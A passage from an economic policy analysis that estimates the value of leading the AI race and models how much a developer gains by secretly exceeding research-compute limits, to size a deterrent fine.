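| One half | $1.90 trillion | $2.53 trillion | $2.38 trillion |
| All | $3.80 trillion | $5.07 trillion | $4.75 trillion |

The estimate depends heavily on the unrepaid share, which nobody outside the companies knows, and hardly at all on the number of rivals. OpenAI is probably a poor guide to Google or Amazon, which had large cloud businesses before the boom. OpenAI's shortfall also includes wages and other costs besides computing.

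Developers also spend different amounts. If a developer accounts for a share s of the total, the condition above implies that it values the prize at X/(1 − s). With unrepaid spending of $1.27 trillion, a developer responsible for 10 percent of it is behaving as if the prize were worth $1.4 trillion, and one responsible for 40 percent as if it were worth $2.1 trillion. The heaviest spender's valuation is more useful for setting a uniform fine.

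### What else the money could be buying

The estimate depends most on the assumption about ordinary revenue, and there is good evidence that this revenue is large. Google Cloud's sales doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and much of the growth came from renting out computing power. Its customers include two competitors in the race, Anthropic and Google. A developer that fell behind could also rent out its computing power to recover some of its money, but it would have to act quickly because servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65 percent of Alphabet's technical spending, generally last six years.

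Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the build-out a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that the cloud division could reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years. If Jassy believes that, cloud revenue is enough to justify Amazon's spending, without a prize for winning the race. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when presenting quarterly results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet in October. Executives at both companies may have larger hopes that they don't share with analysts. Anthropic is more open about such hopes in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

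Some of the spending is meant to protect existing business. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, amid fears that AI was taking business from search. Suppose that losing the race would cost Google $500 billion of its existing value and winning would add $1 trillion. Google would then compete as hard as a newcomer with nothing to lose would compete for $1.5 trillion, so an estimate based on its spending would overstate the new profits it hopes for. A regulator would still need the $1.5 trillion figure, because a violation that improved Google's odds would help it both to gain the $1 trillion and to keep the $500 billion.

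Suppliers also finance some of their own customers. About $35 billion of debt pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use, and the chip company Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer that can pass part of its losses to a supplier will sign contracts for more than it thinks the computing power is worth. If suppliers would bear 40 percent of the loss on a $100 billion contract, signing it shows only that the developer valued the computing power at $60 billion or more.

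Executives may also want a bigger company or a place in history, and they are mostly spending other people's money. In October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, after it reported record capital expenditure and disappointing earnings. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion, and its shares fell too. If managers are building more than shareholders want, their spending overstates what the prize is worth to the company, though it may still be a fair measure of what the prize is worth to them.

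Executives tend to argue that building too little is the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Amodei sees danger on both sides, because a developer with too little capacity loses customers to competitors and one with too much may be unable to pay for it.

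Others see overbuilding. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the build-out needs customers outside the technology sector. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that lenders fear AI companies have borrowed too much without a clear path to profit, and that the sector's need for cash has been compared to the railroad boom of the Gilded Age. Moerdler worries less about the big cloud companies than about specialist suppliers that depend on expensive borrowing and could struggle once computing power is no longer scarce.

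If the sceptics are right, the spending is weaker evidence for a large prize. An executive who built too many data centers because of an optimistic sales forecast expected those sales to repay the money. The waste would then be the result of a mistake about R, and P might have had little influence on the decision.

### Why the estimate is lower than the one from share prices

The contest estimate of the prize, $1.6 trillion, is well below the $3.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion implied by Anthropic's December share price, assuming a middling value for Anthropic's business and a one-in-three chance that it wins. The contest estimate reaches that range only if ordinary revenue repays almost none of the spending, which is hard to believe given how fast cloud sales are growing.

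Developers can't buy as much as they want, which is one likely reason for the gap. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. If current spending is only 70 percent of what developers would spend with enough supply, the estimate rises from $1.6 trillion to about $2.3 trillion.

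Talent and ideas also matter, so a company that doubles its spending while its rivals' spending stays the same may improve its odds much less than the raffle model predicts. A more general version of the model raises each company's spending to a power r before calculating the odds, and total spending is then rP(N − 1)/N. When r is one half, developers spend half as much for the same prize, so the estimate of the prize doubles to $3.2 trillion. Nobody has measured r for AI. A low value would also mean that extra computing power from a violation gives a developer less of an advantage.

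Investors don't seem to believe in the simple contest. In it, each of five equal rivals expects to keep a twenty-fifth of the prize after its race spending, or about $63 billion if the prize is $1.6 trillion. But subtracting a middling estimate of the value of Anthropic's business from the company's value at its December share price leaves at least $1.3 trillion. Investors who pay that much for a chance at the prize must expect a far larger prize, think Anthropic is well ahead, or doubt that competition will use up most of the prize.

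## Estimating the prize from stated ambitions and shares of world output

Share prices and spending both suggest a prize in the low trillions of dollars. The developers' leaders have often described a much larger one, but many of them were raising money when they spoke, and few gave a number.

### What executives have said

The most extravagant claim comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told TechCrunch in 2019 that if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Benzinga recounts that in the same interview, Altman admitted he had no idea how OpenAI would earn revenue. He planned to build an intelligent system and then ask it how to make money for investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later, so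 the remark was at least partly a pitch, although Altman also made the unusual comment for a pitch that no single group of investors should own so much.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On that definition, the potential market is most of what the world pays people to do. When OpenAI set up a company to take investors' money in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The cap is somewhat better evidence of belief than an interview, because investors who think a larger return is possible give up that possible gain by accepting the cap.

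OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the cap, and completed the change that October. Altman, its chief executive, said the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If he meant this, he had become much less confident that the winner would take everything. OpenAI also had a financial motive, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could have reduced its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

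A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used a much smaller figure. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of earning $100 billion in profit, which is less than a tenth of a percent of one year's world output.

Dario Amodei has given the most useful figures. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagined companies that make AI, chips and perhaps AI applications together earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue and being worth about $30 trillion. He raised this as a worry about concentrated wealth rather than as a pitch to investors, though investors presumably read the essay. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

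Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla's humanoid robot could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue, though he was plainly promoting the company. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI's effect could be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and ten times as fast, but he did not say how much of the gain Google would keep. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. If spending an extra $200 billion would raise Meta's chance of winning by ten percentage points, being willing to lose all of it implies that Meta values winning at $2 trillion or more.

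Some of the people who would decide whether to commit a violation may care little about the money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by trustees with no financial interest in the company, that can choose a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a special share that pays them nothing. They also own ordinary shares, but Amodei writes that all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge doesn't make them easier to deter with a fine, since they may want the money just as much if they plan to give it away.

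### The market sizes in the prospectuses

A company that sells shares usually estimates its total addressable market, which is the yearly revenue it would have if it made every possible sale. SpaceX put this at $28.5 trillion in its May 2026 prospectus, including $26.5 trillion for AI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) describes the number as part of SpaceX's marketing to investors. Anthropic was preparing to claim more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Nolan's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (2026). That is about a quarter of world output, which Nolan puts at $120 trillion a year. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, regardless of how much people now pay for software.

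Both figures are pitches, and at least SpaceX's is not credible. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* traces $22.7 trillion of that figure to a measurement of the whole digital economy, which SpaceX relabels as "enterprise applications". The prospectus gives no year for the estimate and warns that it may prove inaccurate. SpaceX's non-AI figures are generous too. The $740 billion market it claims for connecting phones to satellites is 25 to 50 times what industry analysts expect for 2030.

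Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls a $22 trillion market for AI "fiction" in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and look instead at its reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That goal is less than 1 percent of the market Anthropic reportedly claims, and well below the $345 billion that Rolfes thought the company would need in 2030 to justify even its May valuation.

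Counting wages as potential revenue also leaves out AI's effect on the price of work. If AI systems took over $30 trillion of work and charged a tenth of what people had charged, their developers would take in $3 trillion. At the 30 percent after-tax margin that Damodaran assumes for Anthropic, the profit would be $0.9 trillion a year, or 0.75 percent of world output, and several companies might have to share it.

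### Turning a share of output into a present value

Suppose a developer will keep a share s of world output Y as profit next year, and that this profit will then grow at a rate g forever, in line with the world economy. If the developer discounts the future at a rate r, the profits are worth

sY/(1 + r) + sY(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + …

today. Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it, and so long as g is smaller than r, the series adds up to

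PV = sY/(r − g).

The table below uses world output of $120 trillion, growth of 3 percent and the two discount rates applied earlier to the share price. (Growth and discount rates must both include inflation or both leave it out.)

| Share of world output kept as profit | Profit in the first year | Value today at 12 percent | Value today at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $0.12 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $6 trillion |
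| 1 percent | $1.2 trillion | $13 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 10 percent | $12 trillion | $133 trillion | $600 trillion |

Some companies already earn profits on the scale of the first row. The oil company Saudi Aramco made $161 billion in 2022, about 0.16 percent of that year's world output. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent. At that rate, its yearly profit would be about $7 billion, which would have to grow sixteenfold to reach a tenth of a percent of world output. A profit of 10 percent of world output would be roughly three times what all American corporations together earn after tax.

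The formula can also express the earlier estimates as shares of world output. At a discount rate of 12 percent, the $3.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion implied by Anthropic's share price corresponds to profits of about a third of a percent of world output forever, and the $1.6 trillion from the spending contest corresponds to about an eighth of a percent. If the profits start ten years later, investors must be expecting 0.7 to 0.8 percent. Damodaran calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $1.2 trillion a year in ten years' time to justify a $2 trillion valuation. At a 30 percent margin, the profit would be $360 billion, or 0.3 percent of today's world output. Investors who pay these prices expect Anthropic to become one of the most profitable companies in history, but with profits of less than 1 percent of world output.

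The estimate becomes very sensitive to the growth rate, g, when it is close to the discount rate, r. At a discount rate of 12 percent, a 1 percent share of world output is worth $13 trillion if the world economy grows at 3 percent, $60 trillion at 10 percent, $120 trillion at 11 percent and $1,200 trillion at 11.9 percent. At 12 percent growth, the sum is infinite. Amodei thinks AI might make sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent possible, so someone who puts his growth rates into the formula can get any answer from $60 trillion to infinity.

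In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines AI raising everyone in the world to a comfortable standard of living, which would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion, even with no further growth. That is the value to humanity, and a developer would keep only part of it.

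Much of the increase comes from assuming that very fast growth lasts forever. If output instead grows at 20 percent for ten years and then returns to 3 percent, a 1 percent share is worth about $38 trillion at a discount rate of 12 percent. That is nearly three times the figure without the boom, but far below $1 quadrillion.

Discount rates should also rise with growth. With θ equal to 1 in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's interest-rate formula, growth cancels out of r − g, leaving only impatience and the yearly risk of catastrophe. If impatience is 1 percent and there is no catastrophe risk, a 1 percent share of world output is worth $120 trillion, however fast the economy grows. A 5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe reduces that to $20 trillion. Anyone who values a small share of output in the quadrillions has probably raised the growth rate without raising the discount rate.

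### How much of the value a developer could keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits in American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. He found that they kept about 2.2 percent and that customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices. The companies captured roughly 7 percent of the benefit at first, but competition then reduced their remaining profit by about a fifth each year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, describes frontier AI as a technology with widely distributed risks and concentrated rewards. If Nordhaus's estimates applied to AI, the rewards would be widely distributed too.

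Erosion at a rate e changes the formula to roughly sY/(r − g + e). Suppose AI permanently makes the world economy 10 percent larger, which is worth $12 trillion a year. Innovators would keep 7 percent of that at first, or $0.84 trillion. With a discount rate of 12 percent, growth of 3 percent and erosion of 20 percent, their profits are worth $0.84 trillion divided by 0.29, or $2.9 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent they are worth $3.8 trillion, so the discount rate matters much less when profits are short-lived. Both estimates are close to what share prices and spending imply, although they include the profits of chip makers and application companies as well as those of the leading developer.

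Nordhaus measured an average across the economy, including many improvements that nobody could patent or keep secret. Some companies, such as Microsoft in its best years, must have kept far more than 2 percent. The average may still be a reasonable starting point for AI, because prices have fallen so fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (chunks of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That drop of more than 99 percent was a saving for users, whatever happened to developers' profits.

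Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. Brunicki thinks specialized models built on cheap open systems could easily reduce Anthropic's market share. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), some businesses had begun looking for cheaper models by June 2026, and the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all. An essay in Fortune (2026) argued that the leading American labs design their products for only the top 15 percent of the global AI market.

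Damodaran expects the market to split. Basic AI products would compete on cost, while products that replace highly paid workers or draw on a client's private data could keep high margins for longer. But rivals can copy even these products' models by asking them a huge number of questions and training their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some experts suspect much of this was distillation, which would mean Anthropic was selling competitors the means to catch up. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which collect a fee on the sales, supply its computing power and compete with it.

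The case for a much larger share begins with labor. Income from work makes up about 52 percent of world output according to the International Labour Organization, or roughly $63 trillion a year. If one developer's systems took over a fifth of that work at half the price, and half of the revenue was profit, the developer would earn $3.1 trillion a year, or 2.6 percent of world output. No earlier innovation could replace workers in nearly every occupation at once. But the worker's wage only sets a ceiling on the price. If two developers offer equally good AI lawyers, they'll undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of the computing power.

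In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a mathematical model of the race, Tan (2026) gives three reasons why AGI would differ from other technologies. It would replace human thinking at almost no extra cost per task, it could design better versions of itself, and whoever came second would get almost nothing. The near-zero cost would help a monopolist but ruin a company with close competitors, so the argument depends mostly on the third reason. Tan assumes it, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and doesn't derive it from evidence about AI companies. Self-improvement is the best reason to believe it, since a developer whose models speed up its research might stay ahead for as long as the process continues.

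A developer could also stop selling its best model and instead use it to design drugs, trade securities or start companies, which would avoid both price competition and distillation. Altman's 2019 plan to ask an AI how to make money was a crude version of this. The developer might then keep much more than 2 percent of the value of what its AI made. It would still need factories, land, customers and legal permission, and the people who controlled those would demand a share.

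Governments would want a share too. Damodaran points out that AI companies would have their largest markets in the scenarios where the most people lose well-paid jobs. He expects pressure for taxes on AI income and for employers to keep paying the workers they replace. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent. The same rate would leave a developer that earned 10 percent of world output with 2.2 percent, and reduce its prize at a 12 percent discount rate from $133 trillion to $29 trillion.

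A government might seize the company. A 5 percent chance of this each year adds five percentage points to the formula's denominator, which reduces the value of a 1 percent share of output from $13 trillion to $8.6 trillion, or from $60 trillion to $17 trillion with the lower discount rate. The chance of seizure would presumably grow with the profits, since no state could ignore a private company that earned a tenth of the world's income. Directors who expect superintelligence to put their company beyond any government's reach won't subtract anything for taxes or seizure.

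| What the developer expects | Prize at 12 percent | Prize at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All innovators' profits if AI adds 10 percent to output and Nordhaus's pattern holds | $2.9 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 1 percent of output, wearing away by a fifth each year | $4.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 1 percent of output, lasting | $13 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 10 percent of output, lasting, taxed at 78 percent | $29 trillion | $132 trillion |
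| 10 percent of output, lasting and untaxed | $133 trillion | $600 trillion |

The first two rows seem the most plausible to anyone who expects competition to continue. The last row assumes that a developer wins completely, stays ahead forever and pays no tax, but even that prize is small compared with Altman's light cone. A regulator trying to deter the most optimistic developer can't dismiss the lower rows just because they are unlikely.

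### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. They argued that signing early, while such profits still seemed remote, would cost companies little. They measured profits as a percentage of world output, and their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that.

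With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $1.2 trillion a year would give away $10.8 billion under the schedule, less than 1 percent of its profit. One that earned $12 trillion would give away about $2.2 trillion, or 18 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted mainly to spread the benefits of AI, and $2.2 trillion a year would be a great deal of money for that purpose. But the schedule would do little to slow a race, because a developer that expected to earn 1 percent of world output would keep more than 99 percent of that profit, so its incentive to cheat would barely change.

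Tan's model suggests that a windfall clause could have a much stronger effect if it gave the losers enough of the prize to make coming second tolerable. At some level of sharing, developers would no longer gain from deploying a system too early. But they would have to believe that the winner would pay even after becoming far richer and more powerful than the others. OpenAI's profit cap, which was a stricter promise than the Windfall Clause because it left investors nothing above the limit, lasted six years.

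## How much a violation raises the chance of winning

If a developer believes that leadership in transformative AI is worth $10 trillion, a violation that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point brings an expected gain of only $100 billion. Another developer might value leadership at $2 trillion but think that a few months will decide the race. If a violation raised its chance of winning by 50 points, its expected gain would be $1 trillion. Belief in a winner-take-all race, where the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize, matters mainly because it determines how much those months are worth.

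### From months to odds

Gan converts arrival dates into chances of winning with a logit contest, a formula in which arriving earlier helps but doesn't guarantee victory. If developer n arrives at date Tₙ, measured in months, its chance of winning is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + … + e^(−κT_N)).

Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating any one rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month, so each month of lead improves those odds by about 8 percent. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, so if every developer arrived a month sooner, nobody's odds would change.

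Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. Each rival has a weight of 1, and the leader has a weight of e^(0.075 × 12), or 2.46. The three weights add up to 4.46, so the leader's chance of winning is 2.46/4.46, or 55 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. A six-month lead gives 1.57/3.57, or 44 percent.

At a sensitivity of zero, the prize is awarded by chance regardless of arrival date, so nobody gains by hurrying. As the sensitivity grows, the race approaches winner-take-all, where arriving a day early makes winning almost certain. Gan's figure describes a market in which customers can still switch to a better model that comes out later.

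To estimate a director's κ, or sensitivity, one could ask how long a lead over two level rivals would make the company 90 percent sure of winning. A 90 percent chance requires a weight of 18 against the rivals' combined 2, so κ times the lead in months must equal the natural logarithm of 18, which is 2.89. With Gan's κ, the lead would have to be 39 months. A director who answers "six months" is using a κ of 0.48. At that value, a one-month lead raises the chance of winning from 33 to 45 percent, slightly more than a six-month lead does with Gan's κ.

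### How large a head start a violation buys

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. A developer that secretly doubles the share of its computing power used for research has the research capacity it would otherwise have had six months later, so it gains at most six months, and usually a little less. If the law limits capability research to 25 percent of computing power and a developer uses 50 percent, it finishes in 18 months instead of 22, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. If the limit is 5 percent and the developer uses 10, it finishes in 28 months instead of 33.

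Strict limits make large violations more tempting. A developer that ignored a 5 percent limit and put half its chips into research would finish 15 months early, and its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 61 percent. Under the 25 percent limit, the same research effort would raise its chance only to 40 percent. (A tenfold increase in research should also be harder to hide than a doubling.)

Six months is a convenient round figure for the time a developer could gain from a serious but concealable violation. For a developer level with two rivals, that gain adds 10.6 percentage points to its chance of winning, close to the ten points in the earlier examples. Cheating helps almost as much if the developer suspects its rivals of cheating too. If both rivals secretly gain six months and the developer obeys, its chance drops from 33 percent to 24 percent, and cheating restores it to 33 percent.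 A promise that everyone else is complying would therefore do little to remove the temptation to cheat.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Nobody has measured κ for AI. Gan infers it from an assumed racing speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that speed, three companies each put half their computing power into capability research, the most dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. In the model, slowing down by a month from that speed would reduce a measure of the total danger by 8.3 percent. Companies that refuse to slow down must have a reason to hurry that outweighs this reduction in danger.

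Two of the reasons, that companies prefer to be paid sooner and that each bears only a third of the industry's losses from the danger it adds, together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. The contest has to account for the remaining 7.5 points. If there are three companies and half of each one's value comes from the prize, the sensitivity has to be 0.075.

The result depends heavily on the assumed danger. Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, where a month's delay reduces the danger by only 1.7 percent. The contest then has to supply about 1 percent, so the sensitivity is about 0.01, and a 12-month lead raises the chance of winning from 33 to only 36 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, the model can explain why companies race without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts that chance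 at 5 to 10 percent. A developer may race hard because it is convinced that a few months' lead decides who wins, or because it thinks the danger is small, and an outsider can't tell which from its speed alone.

The sensitivity also depends on how much of a company's value comes from the prize, which cannot be worked out from share prices. If the prize makes up a quarter of the value of three evenly matched companies, the sensitivity needed to explain the assumed race is 0.15, and a six-month lead adds 22 percentage points to the chance of winning. If it makes up three quarters, the sensitivity is 0.05 and the same lead adds 7 points. In both cases the lead is worth about 16 percent of what the company would be worth if no catastrophe occurred, because the lead adds more to the chance of winning when the prize is smaller.

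A regulator who trusted the rest of the model could therefore estimate the gain without separating the value of the prize from that of the ordinary business. However, assuming the 25 percent chance of catastrophe reduces the value of the six months by a factor of eight, to about 2 percent of the company.

### Leaders, equals and laggards

The table shows how much a six-month head start raises a developer's chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals if the developer begins a year ahead of them, level with them, or a year behind.

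| Contest sensitivity per month | A year ahead | Level | A year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.01 (fitted to a 25 percent catastrophe risk) | 1.4 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.075 (fitted to a 75 percent catastrophe risk) | 10.7 points | 10.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.48 (six months' lead gives a 90 percent chance) | 0.6 points | 56.7 points | 2.5 points |
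| Winner-take-all | 0 points | 66.7 points | 0 points |

Each month of a small head start raises the chance of winning by roughly κp(1 − p), where p is the developer's chance beforehand. The increase is largest when p is one half. At Gan's sensitivity, a leader with a one-year lead has a 55 percent chance, so it gains as much from another six months as a developer in a three-way tie would. The laggard starts at 17 percent and gains less because it is still behind after cheating.

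When a race is nearly winner-take-all, a developer that is far ahead or far behind has little reason to cheat for six months, because the outcome is almost settled. A developer that far behind would need more than a year to take the lead. Only a developer in a close race has an overwhelming incentive to cheat, and a uniform fine has to be large enough to deter that developer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that close races are dangerous, and much of the later modelling of AI races starts from it. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a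 disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to go below the leader's safety level by at least Δ, so its own project would succeed with probability s − Δ at best. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which gives

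s = Δ/e.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 0.8, that chance falls to 20 percent. Halving the enmity while the lead stays at 0.2 doubles the safety level to 0.4. In a real company, enmity might be the founders' fear that a less careful rival will win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. But uncertainty can either increase or reduce a company's temptation to break a limit. If the sensitivity is 0.48, a company that knows it is a year ahead gains almost nothing from six more months. If it thinks there is an even chance that both rivals have secretly caught up, its expected gain rises to about 29 points. A company that is tied but thinks it might be a year ahead has less reason to cheat than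 it would if it knew it was tied.

### What the fear of catastrophe takes away

A developer collects the prize only if no catastrophe happens first, and its own violation makes a catastrophe more likely. Both facts can reduce the gain from a violation. In Gan's figures, three evenly matched companies, each with an ordinary business worth 100, compete for a prize of 300. If a law holds them all to 5 percent research, each would be worth 200 without a catastrophe. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe under that rule at 40 percent, so each company expects 120.

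One of them now secretly doubles its research to 10 percent. Its five-month head start raises its chance of winning from 33 to 42 percent, and its value without a catastrophe from 200 to 226. A director who saw no danger in AI at all would count a gain of 26. A director who accepted the 40 percent figure but thought the violation itself harmless would count 60 percent of that, or about 16. But the extra research increases the chance of catastrophe to 44 percent, which leaves the company with an expected value of 126 and a gain of only 6. (This leaves out the small benefit of being paid sooner.)

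The violation gains the cheater 6 but costs its two rivals 32, so the combined value of the three companies falls from 360 to about 334. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which treats the race as a set of investment options, concludes that only making developers bear the cost of ruin can stop it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on using special hardware to verify AI agreements, set out a simpler condition for when defection pays. They have rival powers in mind, not companies. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth U, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If one side cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. With a probability d that the race ends in catastrophe and a probability w that the first to cheat wins otherwise, cheating pays only if

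U(1 − d)w > 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. A state will then cheat only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. They think it plausible that inspectors would catch a cheating state before its chance of winning rose that high.

For a company in a three-way race, U could easily be higher. If the prize is all that matters and three equally matched companies all obey the rule, each can expect a third of it, so winning is worth three times as much as obeying. With the same 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a company will cheat if doing so gives it at least a 37 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if it obeys. If it expects a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, it needs a 67 percent chance of winning.

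Once d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is two thirds in this example, no chance of winning is high enough to justify a violation. (The report gives the threshold as 1/U, or one third here, but that doesn't follow from its inequality.) The model probably understates a company's temptation, since a developer with a profitable ordinary business would survive losing the race. It also assumes that the agreement removes all danger and that a violation restores all of it. A company that expects its violation to stay secret and not provoke a wider race will be less afraid.

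A company may join the race even if it greatly fears a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

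Suppose a firm values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −200. If it stays out while its rivals race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, so its expected payoff is −80. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45 percent, which contributes −90, but the firm also has a one-in-three chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, which adds about 18. Its expected payoff is then about −72, so it joins, although it would much rather nobody raced. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, when discussing AI companies' calls for regulation, that a firm like this might sincerely want a limit that bound everyone. It could still be tempted to cheat once the limit existed.

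Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and overestimate its private benefits. They write mainly about powerful nations, but if company directors make the same mistakes, correcting them would reduce the fine needed to deter those directors.

### Whether leads last

The evidence that early leaders will stay ahead comes partly from the companies themselves. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). Investors like to hear that a lead will be permanent, and "anyone" may have meant newcomers more than OpenAI or Google. Still, the prediction is close to a pure winner-take-all view, and it came from a company that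 would be subject to any limit.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has also studied how much AI now speeds up AI research. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

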